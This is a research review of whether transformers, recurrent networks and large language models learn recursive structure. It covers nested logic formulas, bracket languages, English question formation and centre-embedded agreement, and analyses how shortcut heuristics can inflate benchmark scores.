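A test can use a chain such as (1 AND (0 OR (1 AND …))), with a random digit and a random choice of AND or OR at each level. Each level has an even chance of holding a settling digit (a 0 before AND or a 1 before OR), which fixes that level's value regardless of what is nested inside it. A network could read only the outermost *k* levels, use the first settling digit it finds, and guess if there is none.

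The chance that none of the *k* levels determines the answer is 1/2 multiplied by itself *k* times, or 2^−*k*. The guess is then wrong half the time, so the error rate is 2^−(*k*+1) and the accuracy is 1 − 2^−(*k*+1). Reading one level gives 75% accuracy, three levels give 93.8%, and five levels give 98.4%.

This formula doesn't include the total depth, so a network that reads five levels scores 98.4% on chains of six levels or six hundred. On a graph of accuracy against depth, it would look like a network that had learned to evaluate formulas but made occasional errors.

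Two possible repairs each leave a shortcut. The first puts a 1 before every AND and a 0 before every OR, so that none of these digits settles a result by itself. Each level then passes on the value inside it unchanged, so copying the innermost digit always gives the right answer. The second repair replaces AND and OR with XOR, which gives 1 when its two values differ. Every digit then affects the answer, but the order of the digits doesn't matter. The answer is 1 if the number of 1s is odd, so a network can solve the whole chain by counting them.

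No mixture of these repairs makes a chain safe if its values are only 0 and 1. Each level can do just three things to the value inside it: keep it, flip it or overwrite it. A network can find the outermost level that overwrites the value, then count the flips outside it. A better test uses formulas that branch on both sides, such as:

((0 OR (*a* XOR *b*)) AND (1 OR *c*))

The correct answer is always *a* XOR *b*. Setting *a*, *b* and *c* to every combination of 0 and 1 gives eight formulas with the same length, depth and operators, and half of them have the answer 1. Each of these simple methods is right on exactly half of them:

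| Method | Chain of AND and OR, random digits | Chain with digits that never settle | Chain of XOR | The eight branching formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the two outermost levels, then guess | 87.5% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Copy the innermost digit | About 50% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Answer 1 if the number of 1s is odd | 50% | 50% | 100% | 50% |

(The figures for chains assume many more than two levels.)

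A sound test needs many templates, with the deciding digits at different depths and on both sides of the formula. If it used only eight formulas from one template, a network could learn to look only at *a* and *b*. Each formula should also have a partner that differs in one deep digit and has the opposite answer. A network that ignores that digit can get both right only by guessing. Researchers can then run simple methods like those in the table on the finished set, and rebalance it if any beats chance.

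Removing one shortcut from a test can reveal another. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* includes a task about family relations, in which a step up to a parent counts as +1 and a step down to a child as −1. The total determines the relation, and siblings have a total of 0. If every step went the same way, a network could just count steps, so the chains go both up and down. But the total is even whenever the number of steps is even, which would let a network reject many wrong relations without working out the total. The final version therefore uses wrong relations whose totals have the same parity as the correct one, such as "grandparent" (+2) where the right answer is "sibling" (0).

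The same paper has a useful check for leaks. It tests a network that can't have the information it needs. The task was to decide whether a path connects two points, and information could travel only one link per step. After one step, a network should therefore do no better than 50% on paths of 12 links. Networks trained to give an answer after every step scored between 65% and 70%, presumably because they had learned a statistical cue, such as how many links the graph contained.

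### Zhiyuan He's test of depth and length

*Exploring Depth Generalization in Large Language Models for Solving Recursive Logic Tasks*, by Zhiyuan He, argues that depth is a much greater obstacle for transformers than length. He trained GPT-2, a small transformer from 2019, from logical formulas with at most five operators, and tested it on formulas with up to 14. The formulas used AND, OR and NOT in postfix notation. The table gives the accuracy for each combination, where 0.50 is equivalent to guessing:

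| Operators | Depth 4 | Depth 5 | Depth 6 | Depth 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.98 | – | – |
| 6 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.64 | – |
| 7 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| 8 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 9 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| 11 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| 12 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 13 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| 14 | – | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.53 |

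The paper summarises the table with correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and measure how closely two quantities follow a straight line. The average correlation between depth and accuracy was −0.92 among formulas of the same length, while that between length and accuracy was only −0.21 among formulas of the same depth.

The table supports part of this conclusion. With ten operators, for example, accuracy falls from 0.80 at depth 4 to 0.51 at depth 7, so depth affects accuracy even when length is constant.

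But length also matters a great deal. The training data included formulas of depths 4 and 5, yet accuracy at both depths falls as the number of operators rises from five to seven. At depth 4 it falls from 1.00 to 0.86 to 0.70, and at depth 5 it falls from 0.98 to 0.57. With five operators, going from depth 4 to depth 5 lowers accuracy by only 0.02.

The correlations obscure this because accuracy drops sharply just beyond the training lengths and then levels off, rather than falling in a straight line. The published figures for length also appear to omit the formulas with five operators. Including them changes the correlation at depth 4 from −0.31 to about −0.60, and at depth 5 from −0.18 to about −0.50.

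The correlations for depth have a different problem, since each rests on only three or four data points. With three evenly spaced depths, any steady decline, however small, gives a correlation of −0.87 or stronger. The strongest correlation in the paper, −0.997, is for formulas with 14 operators, where accuracy falls by only 15 points.

The training limit also made it impossible to test depth separately from length. A formula of depth 6 needs at least six operators, and no training formula had more than five. Every formula deeper than those in training was therefore longer too. Training on formulas with up to 14 operators but a depth of no more than 5 would have avoided this.

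According to the paper, each layer resolves one level of nesting, so a network runs out of layers on deeply nested formulas. The evidence comes from converting the hidden state at the end of the formula into a prediction after each of six layers. The correct answer tended to appear in later layers for deeper formulas. After the third layer, the network's score for the correct answer was 0.89 at depth 2 and 0.33 at depth 5. Adding an operator without adding depth hardly changed the results.

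However, all five formulas in this demonstration have an outermost OR with a 1 on its left. One of them, in ordinary notation, is (1 OR ((1 AND 0) AND 1)). In each formula, that 1 is enough to make the result 1, so the network never needed to evaluate the deeper levels. The readings suggest that deeper formulas took more layers to process, but they don't suggest that each layer resolved one level of nesting.

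The comparison of model sizes also counts against the explanation that the number of layers limits the depth a network can handle. At every depth up to ten, the accuracy of networks with four and eight layers differed by no more than one percentage point. If layers were the limit, the eight-layer network should have coped with deeper formulas. The faster methods in the previous section also show that a network doesn't always need as many layers as a formula has levels. He attributes the similar results to surface pattern matching, which is plausible, but the experiment didn't compare the networks' errors with those of any specific heuristic.

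Transformers don't always fail so quickly. In *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, an ordinary transformer trained on formulas of up to eight levels averaged 97% on deeper ones. The two experiments differed in several ways, in both formulas and training, so comparing them doesn't show which difference mattered. It would also help to know how well a model could do on each set of formulas by reading only the outer levels.

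He's remedy splits the work between two networks. A *locator* marks the parts of a formula that are ready to evaluate, and a *replacer* substitutes their values and copies everything else. In "1 0 1 AND OR", the locator marks the end of "0 1 AND", and the replacer turns the formula into "1 0 OR". The program then repeats this on the shorter formula.

At depth 12, this method got 66.7% of the logical formulas right, compared with 51.8% for a single network that answered directly. Its accuracy also declined more slowly on arithmetic and truth tables. The improvement shows that breaking up the problem helps, but the program that runs the networks repeats the step, so neither network had to learn to do so.

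### Early tests with brackets

In *Can Recurrent Neural Networks Learn Nested Recursion?*, Bernardy (2018) first tested recurrent networks on a single kind of bracket, and every network exceeded 99% accuracy. Bernardy didn't take this as evidence of recursion, because counting is enough for that task.

The main experiment used five kinds of bracket. The training strings had up to ten symbols, and each test string had another five pairs of brackets around it. After any string, all five opening brackets are allowed, so even a perfect model can't predict exactly which symbol comes next. Bernardy therefore checked only whether the network chose the right kind of bracket at places where one closed. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

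The *LSTM*, a recurrent network with a memory that it can keep or overwrite, was least accurate near the start of the added closing brackets, where it was right about 60% of the time. Its accuracy rose to almost 90% towards the end of the string. Bernardy suspected that it had learned a special rule for the outermost pair. The network would detect by counting when that pair was about to close, and would then only need to have kept the first symbol in memory.

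Depth and length increased together in this test, so the fall in accuracy could be due to either. The scores are also somewhat generous because Bernardy saved 100 versions of each network during training and reported the one that did best on the test strings. Csordás and colleagues avoided this by tuning on a separate depth. A network that Bernardy designed with a built-in stack made no errors on the deeper strings.

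In *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting* (2019), Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues trained small LSTMs on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of 52 to 100, many of them more deeply nested. With one kind of bracket, nine of ten LSTMs were perfect on the longer strings, and the tenth made one mistake. A single memory unit was practically enough. These results clearly show that an exact non-recursive algorithm can pass a test of greater depth.

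With two kinds of bracket, the LSTMs, which had only four memory units, hadn't learned the shallow task. Their typical score on new strings of familiar length was just 31%. The typical LSTM got only 0.2% of the longer strings completely right, but that doesn't by itself show a failure to generalise.

Even with several kinds of bracket, a network can answer some test questions by counting. In one earlier test, LSTMs had to supply the missing last bracket of a balanced string, and they were almost always right. But Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019) point out in *Memory-Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks Can Learn Generalized Dyck Languages* that a network can do this with a separate counter for each kind of bracket. In ([][] the square brackets balance and one round bracket is open, so the missing bracket must be round. The order of the brackets doesn't matter, because only one is still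 open.

Requiring the model to give every legal next symbol at each point in the string removes this loophole. On that harder test, a recurrent network with a stack was perfect on longer and deeper strings in eight of ten runs, while no ordinary LSTM scored above 5%. The stack made the task easier to learn. But the ordinary LSTMs had again struggled with the training strings, so we can't tell from their scores how they would handle deeper nesting if they mastered shallow nesting first.

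### Models trained on the web

In all these experiments, the researchers generated the training data themselves, so they knew the greatest depth each network had seen. That is much harder to establish for a language model trained on web text. Bernardy notes that very deep nesting is rare in everyday language but can occur in program code, logical formulas and perhaps legal texts. A model could have been trained on thousands of deeply nested brackets in code before a researcher tests it on supposedly unseen depths.

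Familiar vocabulary can inflate scores too. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) tested whether pretrained models could combine known words in new ways, then repeated the tests with words absent from their original training data. Accuracy dropped drastically for these models but not for models trained from scratch, so some of the original scores had depended on earlier exposure to the words. A depth test could similarly replace AND and OR with invented operators, although unfamiliar symbols might also make the task harder for reasons unrelated to nesting.

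Another approach is to compare performance with and without the held-out material in the training data. *Sequential Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2024) acknowledges that pretraining may already have included the combinations it treats as new. But the models did much better when the training set also included those combinations, so any exposure during pretraining hadn't been enough for them to master the task.

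A model that gets formulas of depth 20 right may have learned from examples just as deep, so its success doesn't by itself show that it can handle deeper nesting than it has seen. Earlier exposure to such examples wouldn't explain errors, though length, position or an incomplete grasp of the shallow task might.

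## Which rule does a network choose when its training data fit two?

To find out which rule a network learns, researchers train it on examples that fit both a hierarchical rule, which depends on how the parts of a sentence nest, and a linear rule, which depends only on word order. Then they test it on examples where the rules disagree. Transformers often learn the hierarchical rule, though this depends on their data, their training and chance. Most of these tests use only one level of nesting, so they can't show that the rule would work at every depth.

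### Two ways to form a question

English speakers turn "My walrus does move" into a question by moving the auxiliary verb "does" to the front. A network could learn to move the main verb's auxiliary, which means finding the main clause, or simply to move the first auxiliary in the sentence. Both rules work for this example from *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*:

- Statement: My walrus does move the dogs that do wait.
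- Question under either rule: Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait?

They disagree when a clause with its own auxiliary comes between the subject and the main verb:

- Statement: My walrus who doesn't sing does move.
- Moving the main auxiliary: Does my walrus who doesn't sing move?
- Moving the first auxiliary: Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?

Chomsky argued that children rarely hear decisive questions like this one, yet all learn to move the main auxiliary, so they must have an innate bias towards hierarchical rules. Other linguists dispute how rare such questions are.

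*Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2018) put neural networks in a similar position. A marker after each statement indicated whether the network should turn it into a question or copy it unchanged. The training questions never had a clause attached to the subject, but some of the copied statements did. Without those statements, a network could have learned that such sentences don't exist. Because the networks often garbled the rest of a question after its first word, the main score was how often a decisive question began with the main auxiliary. A score near 0% can therefore mean that a network has learned to consistently move the first auxiliary.

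The copied statements also hint at the hierarchical rule. In "the walruses that the newt does confuse do high_five your peacocks", the second auxiliary is "do" because it agrees with "walruses", not with the nearer noun "newt". When the researchers used auxiliaries such as "can" and "will", which don't change with the subject, all six types of network were less likely to move the main auxiliary. The training data were ambiguous only about the rule for questions, and the rest of the data favoured hierarchy.

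### Early results favoured built-in trees

A network might move the main auxiliary because of some quirk of questions. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, therefore added a second task, changing verbs from past to present tense. In "my zebra by the yaks swam", the verb should become "swims" to agree with "zebra", but a network that matches the nearest noun would write "swim". They trained 100 copies of each design from different random starting weights. These are the median scores for some of them:

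| Network | Moves the main auxiliary | Verb agrees with its subject |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, no attention | 1% | 4% |
| Same network, with brackets in the text marking the phrases | 35% | 0% |
| Recurrent, with attention based on position | 78% | 0% |
| Tree-shaped, given correct sentence structures | 99% | 94% |
| Tree-shaped, given incorrect structures | 5% | 7% |

The tree-shaped network combined words into phrases in the order set by a diagram of the sentence. It was the only design that followed the hierarchical rule on both tasks, and it did so only when given the correct diagrams. Its design didn't force this result, since it learned to move the first auxiliary perfectly when the training examples required it. McCoy and colleagues concluded that generalising as people do may require syntactic structure in the network itself. Later work with transformers showed that this structure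 isn't necessary, at least on these tasks.

### The hierarchical rule can appear late

The first studies of transformers also found that they followed linear rules. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) argued that training in those studies had ended too soon. Researchers often stop training when a network no longer improves on new examples of the kinds it was trained on. At that point, the transformers in this experiment averaged below 40% on decisive questions, but with much longer training they reached nearly 90%. On the tense task, the average rose from below 50% to nearly 80%.

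*Grokking* is improvement on new examples long after a network has fitted its training data. Usually the network goes from memorising answers to learning a rule, but here it replaced one rule with another. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) found that in every run on the original question data, accuracy on decisive questions fell to 0% once the network had fitted the training data. So the networks had all learned to move the first auxiliary before any learned to move the main one.

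The number of layers also mattered. Murty and colleagues trained transformers with two to ten layers, and those in the middle of the range were the most likely to learn the hierarchical rule. The number of layers evidently affects which rule a network learns, as well as how much nesting it can process. If it only limited nesting, adding layers shouldn't have made networks less successful.

### Learning to predict the whole sentence

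*Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* compared five training objectives on five tasks. Language modelling trained the network to predict every word of both the statement and the question. The other objectives trained it only on the output, or on a few words of it. Only language modelling produced high scores on the decisive examples in all five tasks. It averaged about 75% on English questions, and some runs reached 100%.

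A recurrent network also learned to move the main auxiliary when it was trained to predict every word. Recurrent networks therefore failed on questions in 2020 partly because of their training objective, not just their design.

The paper's explanation is that a hierarchical grammar can be the simplest way to describe whole sentences, even if a linear rule is simpler for choosing one auxiliary. It compared several grammars for a verb-agreement task by adding a score for simplicity to a score for how well each grammar fits the data. Both are logarithms of probabilities, so a total closer to zero is better:

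| Grammar | Data with 120 sentence types | Data with 12 sentence types |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | −367 − 639 = −1,006 | −169 − 34 = −203 |
| Linear | −619 − 616 = −1,235 | −190 − 30 = −220 |
| Any word type can follow any other | −58 − 2,297 = −2,355 | −51 − 121 = −172 |

When the training data had 120 sentence types, the hierarchical grammar had the best total, and transformers trained on them followed the hierarchical rule almost perfectly. With 12 types, the grammar with almost no structure had the best total, and the transformers showed no preference between the hierarchical and linear rules.

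This fits the explanation, but two datasets are little evidence for a general law. The larger hierarchical grammar also produces only 180 sentence types, so favoring it doesn't amount to favoring unlimited recursion. Qin and colleagues point out that simplicity also doesn't explain why networks learn the hierarchical rule late or, in some runs, never.

### How the data steer the choice

Qin and colleagues tested whether the copied statements affect which rule a network learns. They varied these statements and kept the training questions the same. For each version of the data, they trained 50 networks that differed only in their *random seed*, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. None of the 50 networks learned the hierarchical rule when no copied statement had a centre-embedded clause, but most learned it when every copied statement had one. Replacing just 1% of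 these statements with ones whose clauses came at the end made networks much less likely to learn the rule.

With mixed data, networks that differed only in their random seed could learn opposite rules. On questions where the two rules give different answers, runs that settled scored either 0% or 100%, while others kept swinging between high and low scores. An average of 75% may therefore match hardly any individual network's score.

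Competition between the two rules inside a network may explain the swings. In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, researchers switched off some of the attention heads in a partly trained transformer that scored 30% on decisive questions. With one selection of heads, the network scored 100%. With another, it scored 0% but still answered the familiar questions perfectly. When the training data included 10,000 decisive examples, the researchers could no longer find a selection that followed the linear rule.

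Variety mattered as well. Qin and colleagues counted the different sentence structures among centre-embedded copied statements:

- With fewer than five structures, training was stable, but the networks didn't learn a general rule.
- With 5 to 20, the results were unstable.
- With 50 or more, the networks reliably learned to move the main auxiliary.

When all the copied statements had the same structure, the network moved the main auxiliary in sentences with that structure or a similar one. In very different sentences, it chose the correct auxiliary about 25% of the time, no better than picking one of the four at random. If the test had included only familiar structures, the network would have seemed to follow the hierarchical rule.

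### What has held up since

The finding that networks tend to settle on distinct rules has held up well. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 79 transformers to form questions, and the models fell into two groups, one following a linear rule and the other a hierarchical rule.

They also trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of one kind of bracket. In training, every string was either balanced or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The test strings had equal numbers of each, but in the wrong order, such as `)(`. Some networks accepted these strings because the totals matched, while others rejected them because the nesting was wrong. One-layer networks never learned to check the nesting, and two-layer networks learned this more often than three-layer ones, which again suggests that an intermediate number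 of layers works best.

A third group of networks accepted any test string that began with an opening bracket. They can't have used this rule on familiar strings, where they were at least 99% accurate, because it would have accepted half of the unbalanced ones. A network can therefore use one method on familiar inputs and a cruder one on unfamiliar ones.

The evidence from questions looks weaker when the whole question is judged, not just its first word. In *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, DuSell and Cotterell (2025) found that an ordinary transformer tended to begin correctly, with the main auxiliary, but assigned a higher probability to the complete question produced by the linear rule than to the correct one. A network that gets the first word right may therefore still be unable to carry out the rest of the transformation.

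They then replaced some of the transformer's attention with a stack that could track several possible sentence structures at once. This version produced the whole question correctly 32% of the time, compared with about 0% for most earlier networks. But all their transformers, with or without stacks, still favoured the linear rule on a version of the tense task, so learning to predict every word doesn't guarantee a hierarchical rule. These networks were much smaller than those in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, and longer training might have changed the result.

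Results from more natural text are mixed. *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023) trained networks on speech addressed to children, and neither of its two models consistently preferred the correct questions. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) used a broader mix of speech and simple writing. Networks trained on only 10 million words did better than chance on a set of grammatical tests that included questions, but they improved less with more input than children do.

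A rule learned in one language also carries over only weakly to another. In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on a first language and then on English text with the decisive examples of verb agreement removed. Including such examples in the first language raised accuracy in English by 1.7 percentage points when that language was German, 1.0 when it was Russian and 0.5 when it was Japanese. All these scores stayed below 55%, and guessing would give 50%. Even when both languages were English, the benefit disappeared if the two stages used separate codes for the same words, so what the networks had learned about structure was tied to particular words.

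### One level of nesting isn't enough

A network could pass the question test with a non-recursive rule that moves the second auxiliary if "who" or "that" comes before the first auxiliary, and moves the first auxiliary otherwise. This rule picks the right auxiliary for every sentence in the artificial language from 2018, because a clause attached to a noun in that language never contains another such clause. Most of the later question experiments used the same language or a close variant.

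The rule fails as soon as there is a second level:

| Statement | First auxiliary | "Who" or "that" rule | Main auxiliary |
|---|---|---|---|
| My walrus does move the dogs that do wait. | does | does | does |
| My walrus who doesn't sing does move. | doesn't | does | does |
| My walrus that the yak who doesn't sing doesn't like does move. | doesn't | doesn't | does |

There is no direct evidence that networks learn this rule, but a test can't rule it out without sentences like the last one. Some tests allow an even simpler method. *How poor is the stimulus?* acknowledges that a network could pass its test by always choosing the last auxiliary.

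The bracket experiments have a similar limitation. The "hierarchical" networks in the study by Li and colleagues could simply be counting, which is enough when there is only one kind of bracket. Murty and colleagues ruled out simple counting by using 20 kinds of bracket, but none of their training or test strings nested brackets more than ten levels deep.

Tests that do use deeper nesting have given conflicting results. Lakretz, Crabbé and colleagues (2021), in *Can RNNs Learn Recursive Nested Subject-Verb Agreements?*, trained six types of recurrent network on artificial centre-embedded sentences. All six handled longer gaps between subject and verb than those in training, but none handled deeper nesting reliably. They tended to get the innermost and outermost verbs right and the middle ones wrong, as if they stored only the first noun and the most recent ones. Some were inaccurate even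 within the range of their training data, so greater depth can't explain all their errors.

By contrast, once *ReCOGS* (2023) had dealt with the problem of unfamiliar lengths, it found that models trained on sentences with up to 2 levels of nesting could translate sentences with 3 to 12 levels into logical formulas. But each new clause in these sentences comes at the end, as in "John knows that Noah knows that …", so they are less demanding than centre-embedded sentences.

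## Can language models follow nested sentences as well as people can?

Strong language models now answer questions about sentences with two centre-embedded clauses far more accurately than people do. But their accuracy depends on things that wouldn't affect a recursive procedure, such as whether the sentence makes sense and which examples come before it. People have similar weaknesses. On most of the tests, a model can also match human scores without processing the sentences recursively.

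### Matching verbs to nouns

Researchers test verb agreement in nested sentences by stopping a sentence just before a verb and checking whether the model gives a higher probability to the singular or plural form, such as "holds" or "hold".

In "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are new", the first verb, "holds", agrees with the second noun, "man", and the second verb, "are", agrees with the first noun, "keys". The last noun before "holds" is the plural "cabinets", so a model that matched each verb to the nearest noun would choose "hold" instead.

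Another clause adds a third pair: "The keys that the men that the boy near the cars knows hold are new."

| Correct verb | Its subject | Nearest noun | Verb that would match the nearest noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| knows | boy | cars | know |
| hold | men | cars | hold |
| are | keys | cars | are |

Only the first verb exposes the heuristic, because the other two subjects happen to be plural, like "cars".

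Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues gave this test to eight transformers in *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?* (2022), up from four in a preprint, *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (2021). When the inner noun and verb were next to each other, as in "the man holds", four versions of GPT-2 almost always chose the right inner verb. The researchers then put three words between them, as in "the man near the cabinet holds". All four models did worse than chance on these sentences when the inner noun was singular and the other two nouns were plural.

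The same models stayed above chance on the outer verb, even though it was further from its subject, so distance alone can't explain their failure on the inner verb. An earlier study of a recurrent network, *What Limits Our Capacity to Process Nested Long-Range Dependencies in Sentence Comprehension?* (Lakretz, Dehaene and King, 2020), suggests a possible reason. It describes some units that carry a noun's number (singular or plural) across a long gap and others that hold only the number of the last noun. The outer noun takes up the long-range units, so the inner verb depends on the others, and a noun such as "cabinets" overwrites the number they hold. It is unknown whether GPT-2 fails for the same reason.

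### Worse than guessing

Random guessing would be wrong about half the time, so a model that is wrong much more often must be responding to something that points to the wrong answer.

Lampinen (2024), in *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?*, published figures that help to identify the cause. He tested Chinchilla, a 2022 model with 70 billion adjustable weights, on every combination of singular and plural nouns. The table gives its error rates on the inner verb, first with no prompt and then after two or eight example sentences:

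| Outer noun | Inner noun (the subject) | Nearby noun | No prompt | Two examples | Eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| plural | singular | plural | 91.8% | 19.2% | 15.8% |
| singular | singular | plural | 72.0% | 7.6% | 8.0% |
| plural | singular | singular | 40.8% | 5.9% | 6.2% |
| singular | singular | singular | 25.3% | 4.2% | 4.4% |
| singular | plural | singular | 14.9% | 11.8% | 3.6% |
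| plural | plural | singular | 8.6% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| singular | plural | plural | 0% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| plural | plural | plural | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With no prompt, Chinchilla was biased towards plural verbs. It chose a plural verb 25% of the time even when all three nouns were singular. Lakretz and colleagues found the same bias in GPT-2, and suggest that it arises because English marks the singular verb with an added "s".

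This preference alone can't explain the worst result, because it would produce the same error rate in all four rows with a singular subject. The error rate instead rose from 25% to 41% with a plural outer noun, to 72% with a plural nearby noun, and to 92% with both. Matching the verb to the nearest noun doesn't explain the results either. That rule would always fail when the subject was plural and the nearby noun singular, but Chinchilla was wrong in only 9% to 15% of those cases. Its answers seem to reflect several conflicting cues, including the correct one.

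The average error rate over the eight rows is 32%, so a single overall score would have shown a model doing fairly well.

### People had practice

Lakretz and colleagues reported that people, unlike the models, stayed above chance on the hardest sentences. Lampinen points out that the people had completed 40 training trials, which included every type of sentence in the test, and had received feedback after each answer. The models had received no instructions or examples.

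He therefore gave Chinchilla a short prompt. One version had just two sentences, "The computer that the children build is fancy" and "The chairs that the professor buys are uncomfortable". Neither has a noun between the inner subject and its verb, and the prompts shared no nouns or verbs with the test. Errors in the hardest condition still fell from 92% to 19%, a lower rate than people's. With the same prompts, a model a tenth of the size made errors 25% of the time.

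Lampinen also reanalyzed the human data. People weren't clearly better than chance when they first saw the hardest sentences after training. They may have improved with practice, but only 55 people finished the experiment and each saw this type of sentence five times, so the evidence is weak. The comparison still isn't exact, because the people read Italian and could report a mistake at any point up to the end of the sentence, while the models read English and had to choose the verb immediately.

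### Does a prompt reveal an ability or supply a pattern?

The strongest evidence that Chinchilla could already follow nested sentences comes from a prompt without nested clauses. The prompt had eight sentences such as "The singers know that the violinist plays", in which each noun's verb comes before the next noun. Chinchilla still made far fewer errors than people did in the hardest condition. Lampinen suggests that a prompt mainly establishes that the text will be grammatical, which can't be assumed of writing on the internet.

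He also searched Chinchilla's web training data. No test sentence appeared there, and a broader search for the same structure found only 181 matches. The 50 he read all began with a singular noun, usually in a phrase like "The fact that the …", and at least seven contained clear grammatical errors. Chinchilla therefore couldn't have passed the test by memorizing its sentences, although its training data included related ones.

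But the prompts also changed the relative influence of different cues. When a prompt contained mostly sentences with a singular outer noun and a plural inner one, errors rose on sentences with the opposite arrangement. The eight-example prompt raised errors on the outer verb from 4% to 21% for sentences with a plural outer noun, a singular inner noun and a plural nearby noun.

To make the test harder, Lampinen added another clause at the start, so that three nouns had to be matched with later verbs. None of the examples in the prompt was nested this deeply. Errors on the innermost verb in the hardest condition rose from 16% to 39%, still below people's error rate on the easier sentences. Adding two more plural nouns just before the verb raised the error rate from 16% to only 20%. With a prompt, outer nouns therefore caused more errors than nearby ones.

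These results show that the model's ability extends beyond its examples, but not that the ability is recursive. In these sentences, the subject of the innermost verb is always the noun straight after the last "that" or "whom", and the subject of the outermost verb is always the first noun. A model that used these two rules would get both verbs right at any depth. A middle verb, such as "hold" in the sentence about the keys, would be a better test because neither rule covers it. Chinchilla evidently wasn't applying the first rule consistently, since the extra outer noun affected its answers.

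### Who did what to whom?

Questions about meaning can test every pair of noun and verb in a sentence. In *Sparks of Pure Competence in LLMs*, Hardt (2025) tested GPT-4 in late 2024 on sentences with up to four embedded clauses. A typical sentence with two is "The teacher the student the driver saw hit is happy". The answer to "Who saw who?" is that the driver saw the student. "Who hit who?" is harder because the model has to look past the innermost clause to find that the student hit the teacher.

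GPT-4's accuracy depended heavily on how many solved examples came before the question:

| Question | Examples | Two clauses | Three clauses | Four clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innermost verb | 0 | 50% | 38.5% | 19.5% |
| Innermost verb | 5 | 100% | 90% | 84.5% |
| Next verb out | 0 | 16.5% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Next verb out | 5 | 90.5% | 98% | 41% |
| Next verb out | 25 | 99.5% | 100% | 84% |
| Next verb out, with some longer noun phrases | 15 | 95% | 100% | 63.5% |

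Hardt also surveyed nine people, who were right 89% of the time with one clause, 61% with two and 53% with three. He argues that GPT-4 came closer than people to pure competence, the unlimited grammatical ability that linguists theoretically attribute to speakers. He thinks the examples clarify the task and so reveal an ability the model already has. However, he calls the evidence "far from conclusive". Without examples, GPT-4 did worse than the people at both two and three clauses.

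The examples weaken the claim further because they always had the same number of clauses as the question, so GPT-4 never had to apply what it had learned from them to a more deeply nested sentence.

A model can also find every subject in these sentences without recursion by counting nouns backwards, since the first verb goes with the last noun, the second verb with the second-last noun, and so on. Hardt made some noun phrases longer to stop the model from counting words, but it could still count nouns. Adding a phrase such as "near the cars" would make that method fail, because "cars" has no verb of its own.

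Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, gave people and 31 models the same questions. One sentence was "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat", followed by "Who did the student like?" The solved examples in the models' prompts included none of the difficult structures. On sentences with two centre-embedded clauses, accuracy was:

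- 98% for GPT-5 and o3, two OpenAI reasoning models
- 90% for GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that answers without a separate reasoning stage
- 88% for the largest Llama model, from Meta
- 32% for people

For GPT-5, o3 and GPT-4.1, these sentences were no harder than reworded versions without the nesting. But the human score partly reflects the test conditions. People saw one word at a time, for 0.4 seconds each, and couldn't go back. They then had five seconds to answer, and a late answer counted as wrong. The models could refer to the whole sentence throughout. The questions were only about the innermost clause, which is the easiest to find with a simple rule.

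### When meaning and structure disagree

A model that knows dogs chase cats may interpret "The cat that the dog chased meowed" correctly without analysing its structure. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) tests for this with CenterBench, a set of 9,720 questions about 360 sentences with one to six embedded clauses. Half the sentences are plausible. In the other half, each noun is paired with a verb that suits another noun in the sentence, as in "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail".

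A procedure that used only the structure would do equally well on both halves, so the difference in accuracy measures how much a model relies on meaning. In the implausible sentences, meaning is misleading rather than merely unhelpful, because the usual verb for each noun is present but belongs to something else.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model from Anthropic, shows the effect clearly on the easy questions, such as "What did the dog do?" The table gives its accuracy with and without a chain of thought, which Anthropic calls extended thinking:

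| Embedded clauses | Plausible | Implausible | Gap (points) | Plausible, with thinking | Implausible, with thinking | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.2% | 95.4% | 3.8 | 100.0% | 99.2% | 0.8 |
| 2 | 88.4% | 81.8% | 6.6 | 99.5% | 93.4% | 6.1 |
| 3 | 84.1% | 66.9% | 17.2 | 97.9% | 93.4% | 4.5 |
| 4 | 87.0% | 53.0% | 34.0 | 97.4% | 93.4% | 4.0 |
| 5 | 83.9% | 51.0% | 32.9 | 99.5% | 93.1% | 6.4 |
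| 6 | 80.9% | 43.0% | 37.9 | 94.6% | 91.9% | 2.7 |

When Claude answered without thinking, its accuracy on plausible sentences fell only slowly after the second level of nesting. Judged on those sentences alone, it would have seemed to handle deep nesting well.

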